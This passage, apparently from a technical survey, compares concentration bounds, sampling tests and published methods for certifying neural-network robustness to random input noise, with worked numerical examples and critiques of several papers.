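Lowering the failure probability from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-9}$ makes failures 100,000 times rarer. Hoeffding's bound rises by exactly 50%, because it is proportional to the square root of a logarithm that grows by a factor of 9/4. Bernstein's bound rises by 53%. The exact threshold for uniform noise rises a little more, from 0.060 to 0.097, so Bernstein's bound exceeds it by 20% at $10^{-4}$ but by only 15% at $10^{-9}$.

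In Hoeffding's inequality, the bound δ on the failure probability is exponential in $-t^2$, where $t$ is the threshold, so multiplying $t$ by $c$ raises δ to the power $c^2$. If a classifier's margin is 20% larger than the inequality requires for δ = $10^{-4}$, its failure probability is at most $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$.

As the failure probability δ shrinks, Chebyshev's bound grows as $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ and soon becomes useless. *Stochastic rounding variance and probabilistic bounds* (2022) likewise finds that, for rounding errors in a fixed number of operations, the Hoeffding-type bound is smaller than Chebyshev's as δ approaches zero. The order can reverse at large δ. For errors in both directions under uniform noise, Chebyshev's bound uses the variance and is therefore smaller than Hoeffding's when δ is above about 4%.

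The bound for language-model modules in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* is the sum of a limit on the mean shift and a McDiarmid term, and only the McDiarmid term depends on the failure probability δ. In the earlier example with 784 ReLUs at their kinks, the mean shift stays at 0.196 when δ falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-9}$, and the total rises by 19%, from 0.316 to 0.376.

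A smaller failure probability can have an even smaller effect on a certified radius. Looseness in the relaxation limited most of the radii that Weng and colleagues computed, so a stricter guarantee reduced them only slightly.

### Where Bernstein's bound starts to grow faster

Bernstein's bound is the sum of a square-root term and a linear term in $\ln(1/\delta)$. For moderate δ the square-root term is larger, and the bound grows like Hoeffding's. For very small δ the linear term is larger. Solving the earlier condition for equal terms, $V = M^2\ln(1/\delta)/18$, for δ gives the changeover:

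$$\ln(1/\delta) = \frac{18V}{M^2}, \qquad \delta = e^{-18V/M^2}.$$

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) describes the two parts as a Gaussian tail and an exponential tail. In the weighted version in *Sub-Gaussian Matrices on Sets* (2020), the exponential tail depends on the largest weight.

The error can have a roughly exponential tail when corruption is rare. If an image usually has no corrupted pixels, an unusually large error requires several corrupted pixels at once. Each additional one adds at most $M$ to the error and multiplies the probability by a small factor, so the error exceeded with probability $\delta$ grows roughly in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)$.

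| Noise and weights | $V/M^2$ | δ at the changeover | Bernstein's bound, $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-9}$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, equal weights | 261 | $10^{-2043}$ | 0.072 to 0.111 | 53% |
| Corruption rate 1%, equal weights | 7.84 | $10^{-61}$ | 0.015 to 0.025 | 65% |
| Uniform, one weight raised to 0.1 | 2.94 | $10^{-23}$ | 0.104 to 0.180 | 72% |
| Corruption rate 0.1%, equal weights | 0.784 | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0069 to 0.0126 | 84% |

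If the linear term were the whole bound, the increase would be 125%.

For uniform noise and equal weights, the changeover doesn't matter in practice, because at its δ Bernstein's formula gives a bound of $12V/M$, which is 3.14 here, four times the worst case. With equal weights, the changeover comes before the bound reaches the worst case only if each input's noise has variance below $\varepsilon^2/12$, a quarter of the variance of uniform noise.

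The linear term can also make Bernstein's bound larger than Hoeffding's. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) gives the condition for an average of identically distributed terms. The same comparison for a weighted sum shows that Hoeffding's bound is the smaller one once

$$\ln(1/\delta) > \frac{18\,\big(\varepsilon\|a\|_2 - \sqrt{V}\big)^2}{M^2}.$$

With one weight raised to 0.1 and uniform noise, this happens at a δ of about $5 \times 10^{-13}$.

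### Where Hoeffding's bound meets the worst case

Hoeffding's bound grows without limit as δ falls, although the output error cannot exceed the worst case. The bound is an improvement only while the effective number of inputs, $k$, exceeds $2\ln(1/\delta)$. The two bounds therefore meet at

$$\delta = e^{-k/2}.$$

For any smaller δ, Hoeffding's bound is larger than the worst-case bound. The last column of the table gives the corresponding limit for Bernstein's bound, about $e^{-0.80k}$, with uniform noise and equal weights.

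| Effective number of inputs | Smallest useful δ, Hoeffding | Smallest useful δ, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 20 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| 50 | $10^{-11}$ | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| 100 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | $10^{-35}$ |
| 784 | $6 \times 10^{-171}$ | $2 \times 10^{-274}$ |

With 784 equally important inputs, no realistic confidence requirement comes near the level at which the worst-case bound becomes the better choice. If only ten inputs matter, the worst-case bound is better for any confidence requirement above 99.3%, unless the variance is known to be small.

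Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, derive a similar condition for sums of products. Their two-sided bound improves on a deterministic one when the number of terms exceeds $2\ln(2/\delta)$, which is about 76 for a failure probability of $10^{-16}$. At 99% confidence the formula gives 10.6, which agrees with the plots of Bhola and Duraisamy, where the probabilistic bounds fall below the worst-case bound at about ten operations.

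Ipsen and Zhou's condition, however, uses the total number of terms $n$, because their deterministic bound is $\sqrt{n}$ times the Euclidean length. That bound equals the sum of absolute values, which is the true worst case, only when all terms have the same size. Otherwise it is larger. To compare Hoeffding's bound with the true worst case, $n$ has to be replaced by the effective number of terms. A sum of 784 terms in which ten carry almost all the weight satisfies their condition at a failure probability of $10^{-16}$, but Hoeffding's bound is far above the worst case.

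One should therefore report the smaller of the two bounds, although a combination can be smaller than either. One can apply the worst case to a few heavily weighted inputs and the tail bound to the rest:

$$T = \varepsilon \sum_{i \in \text{heavy}} |a_i| \;+\; \varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta) \sum_{i \notin \text{heavy}} a_i^2}.$$

The earlier output has one weight of 1 and 784 weights of 0.02. At $\delta = 10^{-4}$, its worst-case error is 1.67 and Hoeffding's bound is 0.49. The input with weight 1 contributes at most 0.10, and Hoeffding's bound for the other inputs is 0.24, so adding the two gives a tighter bound of 0.34. At this $\delta$, bounding one input separately helps whenever its weight is more than about half the Euclidean length of the remaining weights.

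*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) presents numoracle, a tool that checks whether numerical programs on graphics processors produce acceptable outputs. Throughout a calculation, numoracle records both a variance proxy and a worst-case bound for each random error component. It keeps a separate total for errors that have only a deterministic bound.

### Many outputs, inputs and time steps

A threshold that holds with high probability for one output on one input can still fail many times over a period of use. Suppose a network has ten outputs like the one in the example and processes a million video frames, about nine hours at 30 frames per second. If each output has a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ on each frame, the expected number of failures is up to 1,000.

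The union bound gives a threshold that holds everywhere at once. For any events $A_1, \dots, A_K$,

$$\Pr(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_K) \;\le\; \Pr(A_1) + \dots + \Pr(A_K).$$

The right-hand side counts a draw once for every event that occurs in it, and the left-hand side counts the draw only once. To keep the total failure probability below δ, it is enough to allow each event $\delta/K$. Hoeffding's bound becomes

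$$T = \varepsilon\|a\|_2\sqrt{2\ln(K/\delta)}.$$

The total failure probability in the table is $10^{-4}$. Ten outputs and a million frames give $K = 10^7$ events, so each event may have a probability of at most $10^{-11}$.

| What the guarantee covers | Allowed per event | Hoeffding | Bernstein, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, one frame | $10^{-4}$ | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| Ten outputs, one frame | $10^{-5}$ | 0.134 | 0.081 |
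| Ten outputs, a million frames | $10^{-11}$ | 0.199 | 0.124 |
| Ten outputs, a billion frames | $10^{-14}$ | 0.225 | 0.141 |

Covering ten million events raises Hoeffding's bound by 66%, and covering a thousand times as many frames raises it by only another 13%. Including downward errors doubles the number of events and raises the bound from 0.199 to 0.202.

In the McDiarmid bound from *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models*, the random part depends on the number of inputs only through a logarithm. With a total failure probability of $10^{-4}$, covering 10,000 inputs instead of one multiplies the random part by 1.39. The paper also derives a second bound from Chebyshev's inequality, in which the random part grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the same change multiplies it by 100.

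The allowed failure probability has to be divided among the statements before the threshold is calculated. Bhola and Duraisamy give the joint guarantee for $n$ statements that each hold with probability $\zeta$ as $1 - n(1 - \zeta)$, so the guarantee for 100 statements that each hold with 99% probability is zero. In their analysis, the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices involves a billion statements. A joint guarantee of 99% then requires a failure probability of $10^{-11}$ for each statement, which makes the Hoeffding multiplier about 2.2 times as large as for a single statement at 99%.

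### When the union bound is wasteful

The union bound does not require the events to be independent. If they are independent and rare, the bound is only slightly larger than the true probability that at least one occurs. For ten million independent events of probability $10^{-11}$, the true probability is 0.000099995 and the union bound is 0.0001. The bound is exact for events that cannot occur together, such as an upward and a downward error on the same output.

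The union bound is looser than necessary when the events tend to occur together. Suppose the camera has a fixed error pattern, drawn once at the factory and repeated in every frame. The error of a linear output does not depend on the image, so it is the same in all million frames, and one frame's threshold is enough for all of them. The union bound would still raise Hoeffding's bound for one such output from 0.120 to 0.190.

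Bounding many intermediate quantities can also give a looser bound than necessary when only their total matters. Shi quotes a standard rounding-error bound for a sum of $n$ products, whose failure probability contains a factor of $n$ from a union bound over the terms. Ipsen and Zhou instead apply a concentration inequality to the total error, and they credit their tighter result to avoiding the union bound. With 784 terms and a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, the union bound raises the multiplier from 4.45 to 5.76.

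The bound on a running total can be tightened in a similar way. Suppose a controller adds up the output errors of 1,000 frames with independent noise, and the total must stay below a limit at every step. Hoeffding's bound for the final total is $0.120 \times \sqrt{1000} = 3.8$. This bound holds for all the steps together with the same failure probability, whereas a union bound over the steps would give 5.0. The reason is that the exponentials in Chernoff's method form a sequence that never decreases on average. For such sequences, Doob's inequality bounds the probability that the largest value exceeds a threshold by the same amount that Markov's inequality gives for the last value.

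Dividing the allowed failure probability equally among the rivals is often a poor choice as well. Consider a classifier with nine rivals, one with a clean margin of 0.125 and eight with clean margins of 0.5, where every margin has the weights of the running example. Allowing each rival a ninth of $10^{-4}$ requires a margin of 0.134, so the close rival fails the test. But the Hoeffding bound for the close rival is $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$, and the bounds for the other eight add up to less than $10^{-68}$, so the total is below $10^{-4}$ and the certificate holds.

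### Why the failure probability cannot reach zero

A bound with $\delta = 0$ must hold for every noise vector outside a set of probability zero. Under uniform noise, such a bound can't be smaller than the worst-case error, 0.784. For example, every pixel lands in the top twentieth of its range with probability $0.05^{784}$, or about $10^{-1020}$, and the output error is then at least 0.706. The same argument shows that the error exceeds any threshold below 0.784 with positive probability.

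Under random-sign noise, the worst corner has probability of about $10^{-236}$, and for any smaller δ the exact threshold is 0.784. If a distribution gives the worst input zero probability, as random-sign noise does in the two-input network, the threshold can have a smaller limit as δ shrinks. Using that limit as a guarantee requires knowing for certain which noise vectors can occur, not only how probable they are.

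Bounds with very small δ also depend on the noise model being right. Shi's tool therefore has a second mode that uses worst-case bounds throughout, without assuming that rounding errors have mean zero.

### How large the error is when the bound fails

A high-probability bound limits how often the error exceeds $T$, but not by how much. Under independent uniform noise, draws whose error exceeds the exact threshold of 0.060 have an average error of about 0.064, so most failures exceed the threshold only slightly. If a lamp also raises every pixel by 0.1 in 0.009% of frames, it is still true that the error exceeds 0.120 with probability at most $10^{-4}$, but practically every failure is now an error of 0.784.

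Reporting the worst-case bound next to $T$ limits the damage. The average excess, which counts a draw as zero if its error is below $T$, is at most

$$\delta\,(B - T) = 10^{-4} \times (0.784 - 0.120) \approx 6.6 \times 10^{-5}.$$

If the noise satisfies Hoeffding's conditions, the inequality applies to every threshold, not just to $T$. Integrating the tail gives a much smaller limit on the average excess:

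$$\int_T^\infty e^{-t^2/(2\varepsilon^2\|a\|_2^2)}\,dt \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2\|a\|_2^2}{T}\,\delta \;\approx\; 6.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Both figures are averages over all draws. The average excess among failures alone is the average excess over all draws divided by the true failure probability, which may be far below δ. An upper bound on that probability therefore cannot limit the typical size of a failure. Without further information, only the worst-case bound limits it.

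## Estimating the failure probability by sampling

Unlike the analytic bounds above, sampling doesn't require an enclosure of the network or a limit on its sensitivities. The method is to draw noise vectors from the stated distribution, run the network on each noisy input and count the failures. A draw counts as a failure if the output error exceeds a chosen threshold or, for a classifier, if the prediction changes.

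### How many draws a test needs

If the true failure probability is $p$, then $N$ independent draws show no failure with probability $(1-p)^N$. A network with $p > \delta$ therefore passes a test of $N$ failure-free draws with probability below $(1-\delta)^N$. To keep this probability at or below $\beta$, the test needs

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{-\ln(1-\delta)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\delta}.$$

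The sampling confidence is $1-\beta$. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.61, which gives 46,050 draws for $\delta = 10^{-4}$. The table compares the number of draws with the multiplier in Hoeffding's bound, for a computer that runs the network a million times a second.

| Failure probability δ | Draws without a failure, 99% confidence | Running time | Hoeffding multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 459 | under 0.001 seconds | 3.03 |
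| $10^{-4}$ | 46,050 | 0.05 seconds | 4.29 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 4.6 million | 5 seconds | 5.26 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 4.6 billion | 77 minutes | 6.44 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 4.6 trillion | 53 days | 7.43 |

Lowering the target failure probability from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-9}$ requires 100,000 times as many draws. The analytic bound takes no extra computation, but its threshold rises by half. Raising the sampling confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of draws.

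A network usually passes such a test only if its failure probability is far below the limit. A network whose true failure probability is half of $10^{-4}$ passes all 46,050 draws only 10% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it needs a failure probability about 44 times below the limit. A longer test can allow some failures. With 201,000 draws and up to ten failures, the confidence is the same, and a network whose failure probability is a third of the limit passes 90% of the time. One must fix the number of draws and permitted failures in advance, because repeating a test until it succeeds invalidates the stated confidence.

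The largest sampled error can also serve as a threshold. With 46,050 samples, we can be 99% confident that a new output error exceeds this threshold with probability at most $10^{-4}$. For the linear output with 784 inputs and uniform noise, the threshold is typically about 0.067, slightly below Bernstein's bound of 0.072.

### What sampling avoids

The number of draws does not depend on the number of inputs, layers or weights. The draws include any mean shift, and a single test covers all rival classes. The noise can follow any distribution that can be sampled, whether or not the inputs are independent.

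The test runs the network itself, so it has no relaxation slack. PROVEN gives only the trivial limits 0 and 1 for the two-input network, but 10,000 draws estimate the probability of a positive output to within 0.016 at 99% confidence.

However, the result applies to only one clean input. Certifying each frame from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would require running the network 1.4 million times a second, even for $\delta = 10^{-4}$.

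### Four meanings of "with 99.99% probability"

Papers on neural network robustness attach the same phrase to different claims.

| Type of claim | What the 99.99% describes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic high-probability bound | The noise | Up to 0.01% of noise draws exceed the bound |
| Worst-case range estimated from samples | The test draws | An unlucky test gives a false range, which noise may then leave often |
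| Failure-free test | The share of noise that causes no failure, stated with a separate sampling confidence | Up to 0.01% of noise draws fail, or more if the test was unlucky |
| Randomized smoothing | The test draws | An unlucky test gives too large a radius for the noise-averaged classifier |

A report of a failure-free test therefore needs two numbers, such as a failure probability of at most $10^{-4}$ and a sampling confidence of 99%. The first limits how often the network may fail, and the second limits the chance that the test result is misleading.

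Randomized smoothing, best known from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, replaces the original classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to its input many times and predicts the class that the original network chooses most often. Suppose that class has probability $q$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. Moving the input by a Euclidean distance $r$ can lower this probability at most to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The class keeps its majority for every shift with

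$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

This is a worst-case radius, even though the procedure uses random noise. If 46,050 draws with $\sigma = 0.25$ all give the same class, then $q$ is at least 0.9999 with 99% confidence, and the radius is $3.72 \times 0.25 = 0.93$. For 784 inputs, this radius covers a box in which each input changes by up to $0.93/28 = 0.033$.

The guarantee does not cover the original network, which may fail on noise that the averaged classifier tolerates. *CC-Cert* adds that the averaged classifier is much slower, because each prediction requires many runs.

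### Certificates from the smallest sampled margin

In *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, Anderson and Sojoudi turn the failure-free test into a search for a certified radius. At each radius, they draw new noisy inputs and compute each input's margin against one rival class. If the smallest margin is not negative, the certificate holds at that radius. A bisection search then tries a larger or smaller radius.

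Their theorem requires

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\delta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\Big)$$

draws, or 25,026 for $\delta = 0.001$ and a confidence of 99.999%. It comes from a general result about optimisation with random constraints and is stricter than necessary here. The elementary argument above needs only 11,508 draws.

The table gives radii for MNIST networks at $\delta = 0.001$ under uniform noise, averaged over ten images with a random rival for each.

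| Network | Worst case (CROWN) | PROVEN | Sampling | Sampling ÷ PROVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20, ReLU | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.350 | 7 |
| 2 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.607 | 11 |
| 4 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.569 | 44 |
| 4 × 1,024, tanh | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.473 | 64 |

Most of this difference probably comes from relaxation slack. On linear classifiers, which have no slack, the sampled radii were only about 1.6 times PROVEN's. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for that factor because it does not use the low variance of uniform noise. Its multiplier at $\delta = 0.001$ is 3.72, while the largest of 25,026 sampled errors corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.33.

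The radii are also larger partly because the sampling guarantee allows rare failures. For the two smallest ReLU networks, Anderson and Sojoudi report an exact worst-case radius of about 0.07, found by an exhaustive solver. With sampling, they certify radii above 0.1 at $\delta = 0.001$, even though some noise within those radii changes the class.

These certificates are proved, but their stated confidence needs a small correction because it applies to one radius and bisection tests several. If it tests 20, the chance of any false pass is at most $20 \times 10^{-5}$, so the confidence is 99.98% instead of 99.999%. In a check with more than 48,000 new draws per network, the observed failure rate at $\delta = 0.001$ was at most 0.006%, far below the permitted 0.1%. This is expected, because a network usually passes the test only if its failure rate is far below the limit.

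In the later paper, Anderson and Sojoudi compare lower limits on the margin at fixed radii and conclude that PROVEN's limits are tighter when the radius is small. For the 2 × 20 network at a radius of 0.01, PROVEN's limit averages 24.5 and the sampled limit averages 14.1. But the smallest margin in 101 draws averaged only 14.3, and it would almost always exceed PROVEN's limit if 99.9% of margins did. The two limits therefore cannot apply to the same margins, so they do not support the conclusion. At larger radii, the sampled limits remain positive where PROVEN's are far below zero, which agrees with the radii in the table.

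The later paper also generalises the method to networks with several outputs by fitting a set, such as a ball, that contains all the sampled outputs. If $k$ numbers describe the set, $k$ replaces the 1 in the formula for $N$. A larger set is sometimes more useful than the smallest one. In one example, every possible output is safe, but the smallest ball around the samples extends into the unsafe region. A larger ball, chosen to stay far from that region, gives a certificate.

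For deep networks, Anderson and Sojoudi suggest replacing the later layers with linear bounds before sampling. This cut the sampling time by nearly a factor of 100 in random networks with up to 25 layers, but reintroduced some slack.

### Estimating a Chernoff bound

The estimated Chernoff bound in *CC-Cert* needs far fewer draws, because it uses the size of each change in the scores as well as whether the class changes. For each image, the algorithm takes 30 batches of 200 random transformations, computes a bound from each batch, and divides the largest bound by 0.9.

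*CC-Cert* tested an ordinarily trained network on 500 CIFAR-10 images under random brightness changes of up to 40%. The network was correct and certified on 55.2% of the images at $\delta = 10^{-4}$ and on 47.8% at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. *CC-Cert* used 6,000 draws per image, while a test that requires every draw to succeed would need 46 billion per image at $\delta = 10^{-10}$.

The difference comes from an assumption. The paper's theorem says that the final bound is too small with probability below

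$$\Big(1 + \frac{200 \times 0.1^2}{C^2}\Big)^{-30},$$

where $C$ is the standard deviation of the exponential divided by its mean. For $C = 1$, which the paper assumes, this is about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. For $C = 10$, it is 0.55. Rare large changes can make $C$ this large.

Suppose the class flips when the scores change by at least 0.3. Transformations usually change the scores by 0.01, but one in 10,000 changes them by 0.5. All 6,000 draws miss these rare transformations 55% of the time, and the algorithm then reports a failure probability below $10^{-10}$, when the true value is $10^{-4}$. The proof also has a gap, because it covers a single value of Chernoff's parameter $\lambda$, while the algorithm chooses the best of 500 values after seeing the data.

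The certified share should stay below the share of images that remain correct on a grid of transformations. In two of the 36 settings, it was higher by the equivalent of one or two images. *CC-Cert* therefore gives an estimate rather than a proved bound.

### Estimating a quantile of the average error

Levene and Harris estimate an upper bound that holds with 95% probability for the mean squared error over a whole test set. They add normally distributed noise to each numerical input and increase the noise from zero to one standard deviation of that input, in steps of 0.01 standard deviations. They repeat this for five datasets.

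With noise on every pixel, the estimated error level for 1,000 MNIST images reached twice the noise-free error when the noise was 0.15 standard deviations. For a breast cancer dataset, it doubled at 0.30. For a heart disease dataset, it had not quite doubled at one standard deviation.

Levene and Harris describe the result as suggesting an upper bound, and it is an estimate with no proved sampling confidence. The largest of 90 simulated errors would give a proved upper limit on the 95th percentile with 99% confidence, because the chance that all 90 errors fall below that percentile is at most $0.95^{90}$, just under 0.01. This limit would still apply only to an average over the test set. Independent errors on 1,000 images largely cancel in that average, so it can stay nearly constant while the network fails badly on a few images.

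### Sampling the ranges inside the network

PT-LiRPA, by Marzari and colleagues, combines sampling with linear relaxation. It runs random inputs from the noise box through the network and records the smallest and largest value entering each ReLU. CROWN then computes its linear functions as usual, using these sampled ranges instead of the worst-case ranges.

In the two-input example, the largest value of $q_1$ in 10,000 samples was 21.9, just below the true maximum of 22. With the sampled ranges, CROWN's lower bound on the output rises from −42 to −34.4.

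A result that Samuel Wilks published in 1942 gives the sample size. The chance that $n$ draws all miss the top fraction $1-R$ of a unit's values is $R^n$. The sampled maximum therefore covers at least a fraction $R$ of the noise with confidence $\psi$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\psi)}{\ln R}.$$

This is the same formula as for the failure-free test, with $\delta = 1-R$ and $\beta = 1-\psi$. It applies to a single limit, either the minimum or the maximum, but Marzari and colleagues apply it to both together. For 99% coverage with 99% confidence, one limit requires 459 draws and both together require 662. With only 459 draws, the confidence for both limits together is 94%.

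For a network with $m$ units, Marzari and colleagues divide both the uncovered fraction and the confidence among the units:

$$n' \ge \frac{\ln(1-\psi^{1/m})}{\ln\!\big(1-(1-R)/m\big)}$$

draws for each unit. They state that 10,000 draws suffice for the two-input example at $R = 0.999$ and $\psi = 0.99$, but with its four hidden units the formula requires about 24,000 per unit.

For a network with 1,000 units, and with coverage and confidence both set to 99%, this version of PT-LiRPA requires 1.15 million draws per unit, or 1.15 billion in total. If the resulting lower function is positive over the whole box, the margin is positive on at least 99% of the noise, with 99% confidence. Running the network on 459 noisy inputs without a failure gives the same guarantee, so this version has no advantage as a test for rare failures.

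### The extreme-value step

Marzari and colleagues also aim for the stronger statement that the linear functions enclose the network for every input in the box. To do this, they estimate how far the true minimum $z_{\min}$ of each unit lies below the smallest sample. They assume that, for small $s$, the probability of a value within $s$ of $z_{\min}$ is proportional to $s^a$ for some exponent $a$.

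Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the two smallest sampled values. Under the assumption, $\big((Y_1 - z_{\min})/(Y_2 - z_{\min})\big)^a$ is approximately uniform between 0 and 1 for a large sample. It is therefore below $1-p$ with probability $1-p$, which gives

$$Y_1 - z_{\min} \;\le\; \frac{Y_2 - Y_1}{(1-p)^{-1/a} - 1}.$$

The published formula has the exponent $-a$ instead of $-1/a$, which makes the correction too small whenever $a$ exceeds 1. The value of $a$ is also estimated from the same samples. Marzari and colleagues say that the assumption holds for networks with smooth activation functions, and that ReLU networks must first be split into linear pieces.

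The assumption describes the limit of infinitely many draws, and with many inputs a practical sample is far from that limit. For example, a first-layer unit with the weights of the running example has an exact range of 0.784 on either side of the clean value. In 350,000 uniform draws, the number used in most of the experiments, the largest deviation is typically 0.075. With $p = 0.01$, the published correction typically extends this to between 0.1 and 0.3, which is still well below 0.784.

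The main reason is the estimate of $a$. Coming close to the extreme value requires all 784 pixels to be near the ends of their ranges, so the true exponent is 784. The samples lie far from that corner and give an estimated exponent of around 3. Moderately increasing the number of draws would not help, because the chance that a draw has every pixel in the half of its range nearest the corner is $2^{-784}$.

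Each of the network's $m$ units has two limits, so the confidence for the whole network is $1 - 2mp$. With 1,024 units, 99% confidence requires $p$ to be about 0.000005. But in Marzari and colleagues' test on an MNIST network with layers of 1,024 units, the bounds became looser than those of α-CROWN once $p$ fell below 0.005, so it is hard to see how the method could produce large certified radii at the stated confidence.

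### Do PT-LiRPA's radii compare with PROVEN's?

Marzari and colleagues report average radii up to 3.62 times CROWN's, 3.31 times PROVEN's and 2.26 times those of randomized smoothing. Each average is taken over ten images.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | PT-LiRPA | PT-LiRPA ÷ PROVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0558 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0665 | 1.9 |
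| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0087 | 3.3 |

The PT-LiRPA paper copies PROVEN's figures from the PROVEN paper because PROVEN's code could not be obtained. The two papers seem to use different images, since CROWN's average radius for the first network is 0.0357 in the PT-LiRPA paper and 0.0316 in the PROVEN paper. I therefore compare each method's radius with the worst-case radius on its own images. On the first network, PROVEN's radius is 76% larger and PT-LiRPA's is 56% larger. On the second, PROVEN's is 47% larger and PT-LiRPA's is 114% larger.

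The methods' guarantees differ more than their test images do. PROVEN's linear functions are valid for every input in the box, and its 99.99% is a probability under independent noise. PT-LiRPA's 99% is the sampling confidence in a worst-case statement that depends on the extreme-value assumption. The randomized smoothing figures are for a different classifier. The ratios between these radii therefore do not show which method gives a larger radius for the same guarantee. If rare failures are acceptable, the failure-free test gives a proved radius of about 0.6 on the first network at $\delta = 0.001$.

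PT-LiRPA may still be useful as a heuristic. On one MNIST image, its ranges for all ten outputs contained the exact ranges and were tighter than α-CROWN's. The output ranges can contain the exact ones even when the inner ranges are too narrow, because the final step still takes the worst case over the box, and the remaining slack can compensate for the narrow inner ranges.

Marzari and colleagues also added the sampled ranges to α,β-CROWN and ran it on tasks from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions. On 24 image tasks, the number of unanswered tasks fell from six to zero, and the total time fell from 1,430 to 426 seconds. On another 72, the number of unanswered tasks fell from two to zero. All eight new answers were "safe", but they are plausible predictions of what a slower verifier would prove rather than proofs.

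### Reaching rare failures with fewer draws

Multilevel splitting reduces the computation needed for sampling by dividing a rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the running example with uniform noise and a clean margin of 0.097, the failure probability is about $10^{-9}$. The error reaches 0.021 in a tenth of draws. Among those draws, a tenth reach 0.038, and among these, a tenth reach 0.050. After nine levels, the error reaches 0.097, and the product of the nine fractions estimates the failure probability.

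At each level, the algorithm keeps the noise vectors that reached the next threshold, copies them and moves the copies at random. The moves preserve the noise distribution, and the algorithm rejects any that would take a copy back below the threshold. With 1,000 vectors per level and 20 moves for each, the estimate takes fewer than 200,000 runs of the network, compared with 4.6 billion for a failure-free test. If the copies spread out well, the standard error is about 28% of the estimate.

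Webb and colleagues applied this method to neural networks in 2018. As *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* points out, their estimate comes without a formal bound. The algorithm follows noise that gradually lowers the margin, so it can miss failures elsewhere. Suppose an isolated failure region has probability $10^{-6}$, and the margin stays high right up to its edge. The first 1,000 draws have a 99.9% chance of missing the region, and later levels concentrate on other parts of the box. The algorithm may then return $10^{-9}$ without any sign of a problem. Ordinary sampling with 4.6 billion draws would find about 4,600 failures in that region.

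If the thresholds are fixed in advance, the splitting estimate is correct on average, even if the copies spread out poorly. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 100 times the true failure probability at most 1% of the time. One hundredth of the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the failure probability with 99% confidence, but the same argument gives no upper bound.

Importance sampling draws noise from a second distribution that makes failures common. Each failure gets a weight equal to its probability density under the real noise divided by its density under the second distribution, and all other draws get weight zero. The expected weight equals the real failure probability. If one can prove that no failure has a weight above $W$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the sample average, which gives an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level.

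For a linear margin, Chernoff's method supplies both the second distribution and the limit on the weights. The second distribution multiplies the probability of each noise vector by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda S}$, where $S$ is the fall in the margin. Every failure then has a weight no larger than Chernoff's bound on the failure probability. With a clean margin of 0.097, that bound is about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, and 46,050 draws lower the proved upper limit on the failure probability to about $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence.

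For a nonlinear network, we must first prove where failures can occur. A linear lower bound on the margin does this, because the network can fail only where the bound is zero or negative. We can then draw noise mostly from that region and run the network on each sample to rule out false alarms, where the bound is zero or negative but the network does not fail. However, if slack in the relaxation makes the bound negative at the clean input, Chernoff's method gives no useful limit on the importance weights.

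## When the noise is correlated, partly known or chosen by an opponent

In the running example, Hoeffding's bound of 0.120 is lower than the worst case of 0.784 because it assumes that the errors have mean zero and are independent from pixel to pixel. Real noise can violate either assumption. The figures below use $\delta = 10^{-4}$ unless stated otherwise.

### Errors that inputs share

A cloud in front of the sun darkens a whole image. Sensors calibrated against the same reference share its error, so they read too high or too low together. JPEG compression rounds the strengths of brightness patterns in squares of 8 × 8 pixels, so each rounding error affects the whole square.

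If all 784 pixels share one error $\eta$, the output error is $7.84\,\eta$. With $\eta$ uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the output error exceeds 0.7838 in one draw in 10,000, so the high-probability bound is almost equal to the worst-case error of 0.784.

Between these extremes, suppose the pixels form blocks, each block shares one error, and different blocks are independent. A block then acts as a single input whose weight is the sum of its pixels' weights, and Hoeffding's bound becomes

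$$T = \varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\,\sum_{\text{blocks } b}\Big(\sum_{i \in b} a_i\Big)^2}.$$

With equal weights, blocks of $m$ pixels multiply the bound by $\sqrt{m}$.

| Pixels that share an error | Independent errors | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 784 | 0.120 |
| Pairs | 392 | 0.170 |
| Squares of 4 × 4 | 49 | 0.481 |
| Rows of 28 | 28 | 0.636 |
| Squares of 7 × 7 | 16 | 0.841 |

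The last value exceeds the worst case, because sixteen independent errors are fewer than the 18.4 that Hoeffding's bound needs at this δ.

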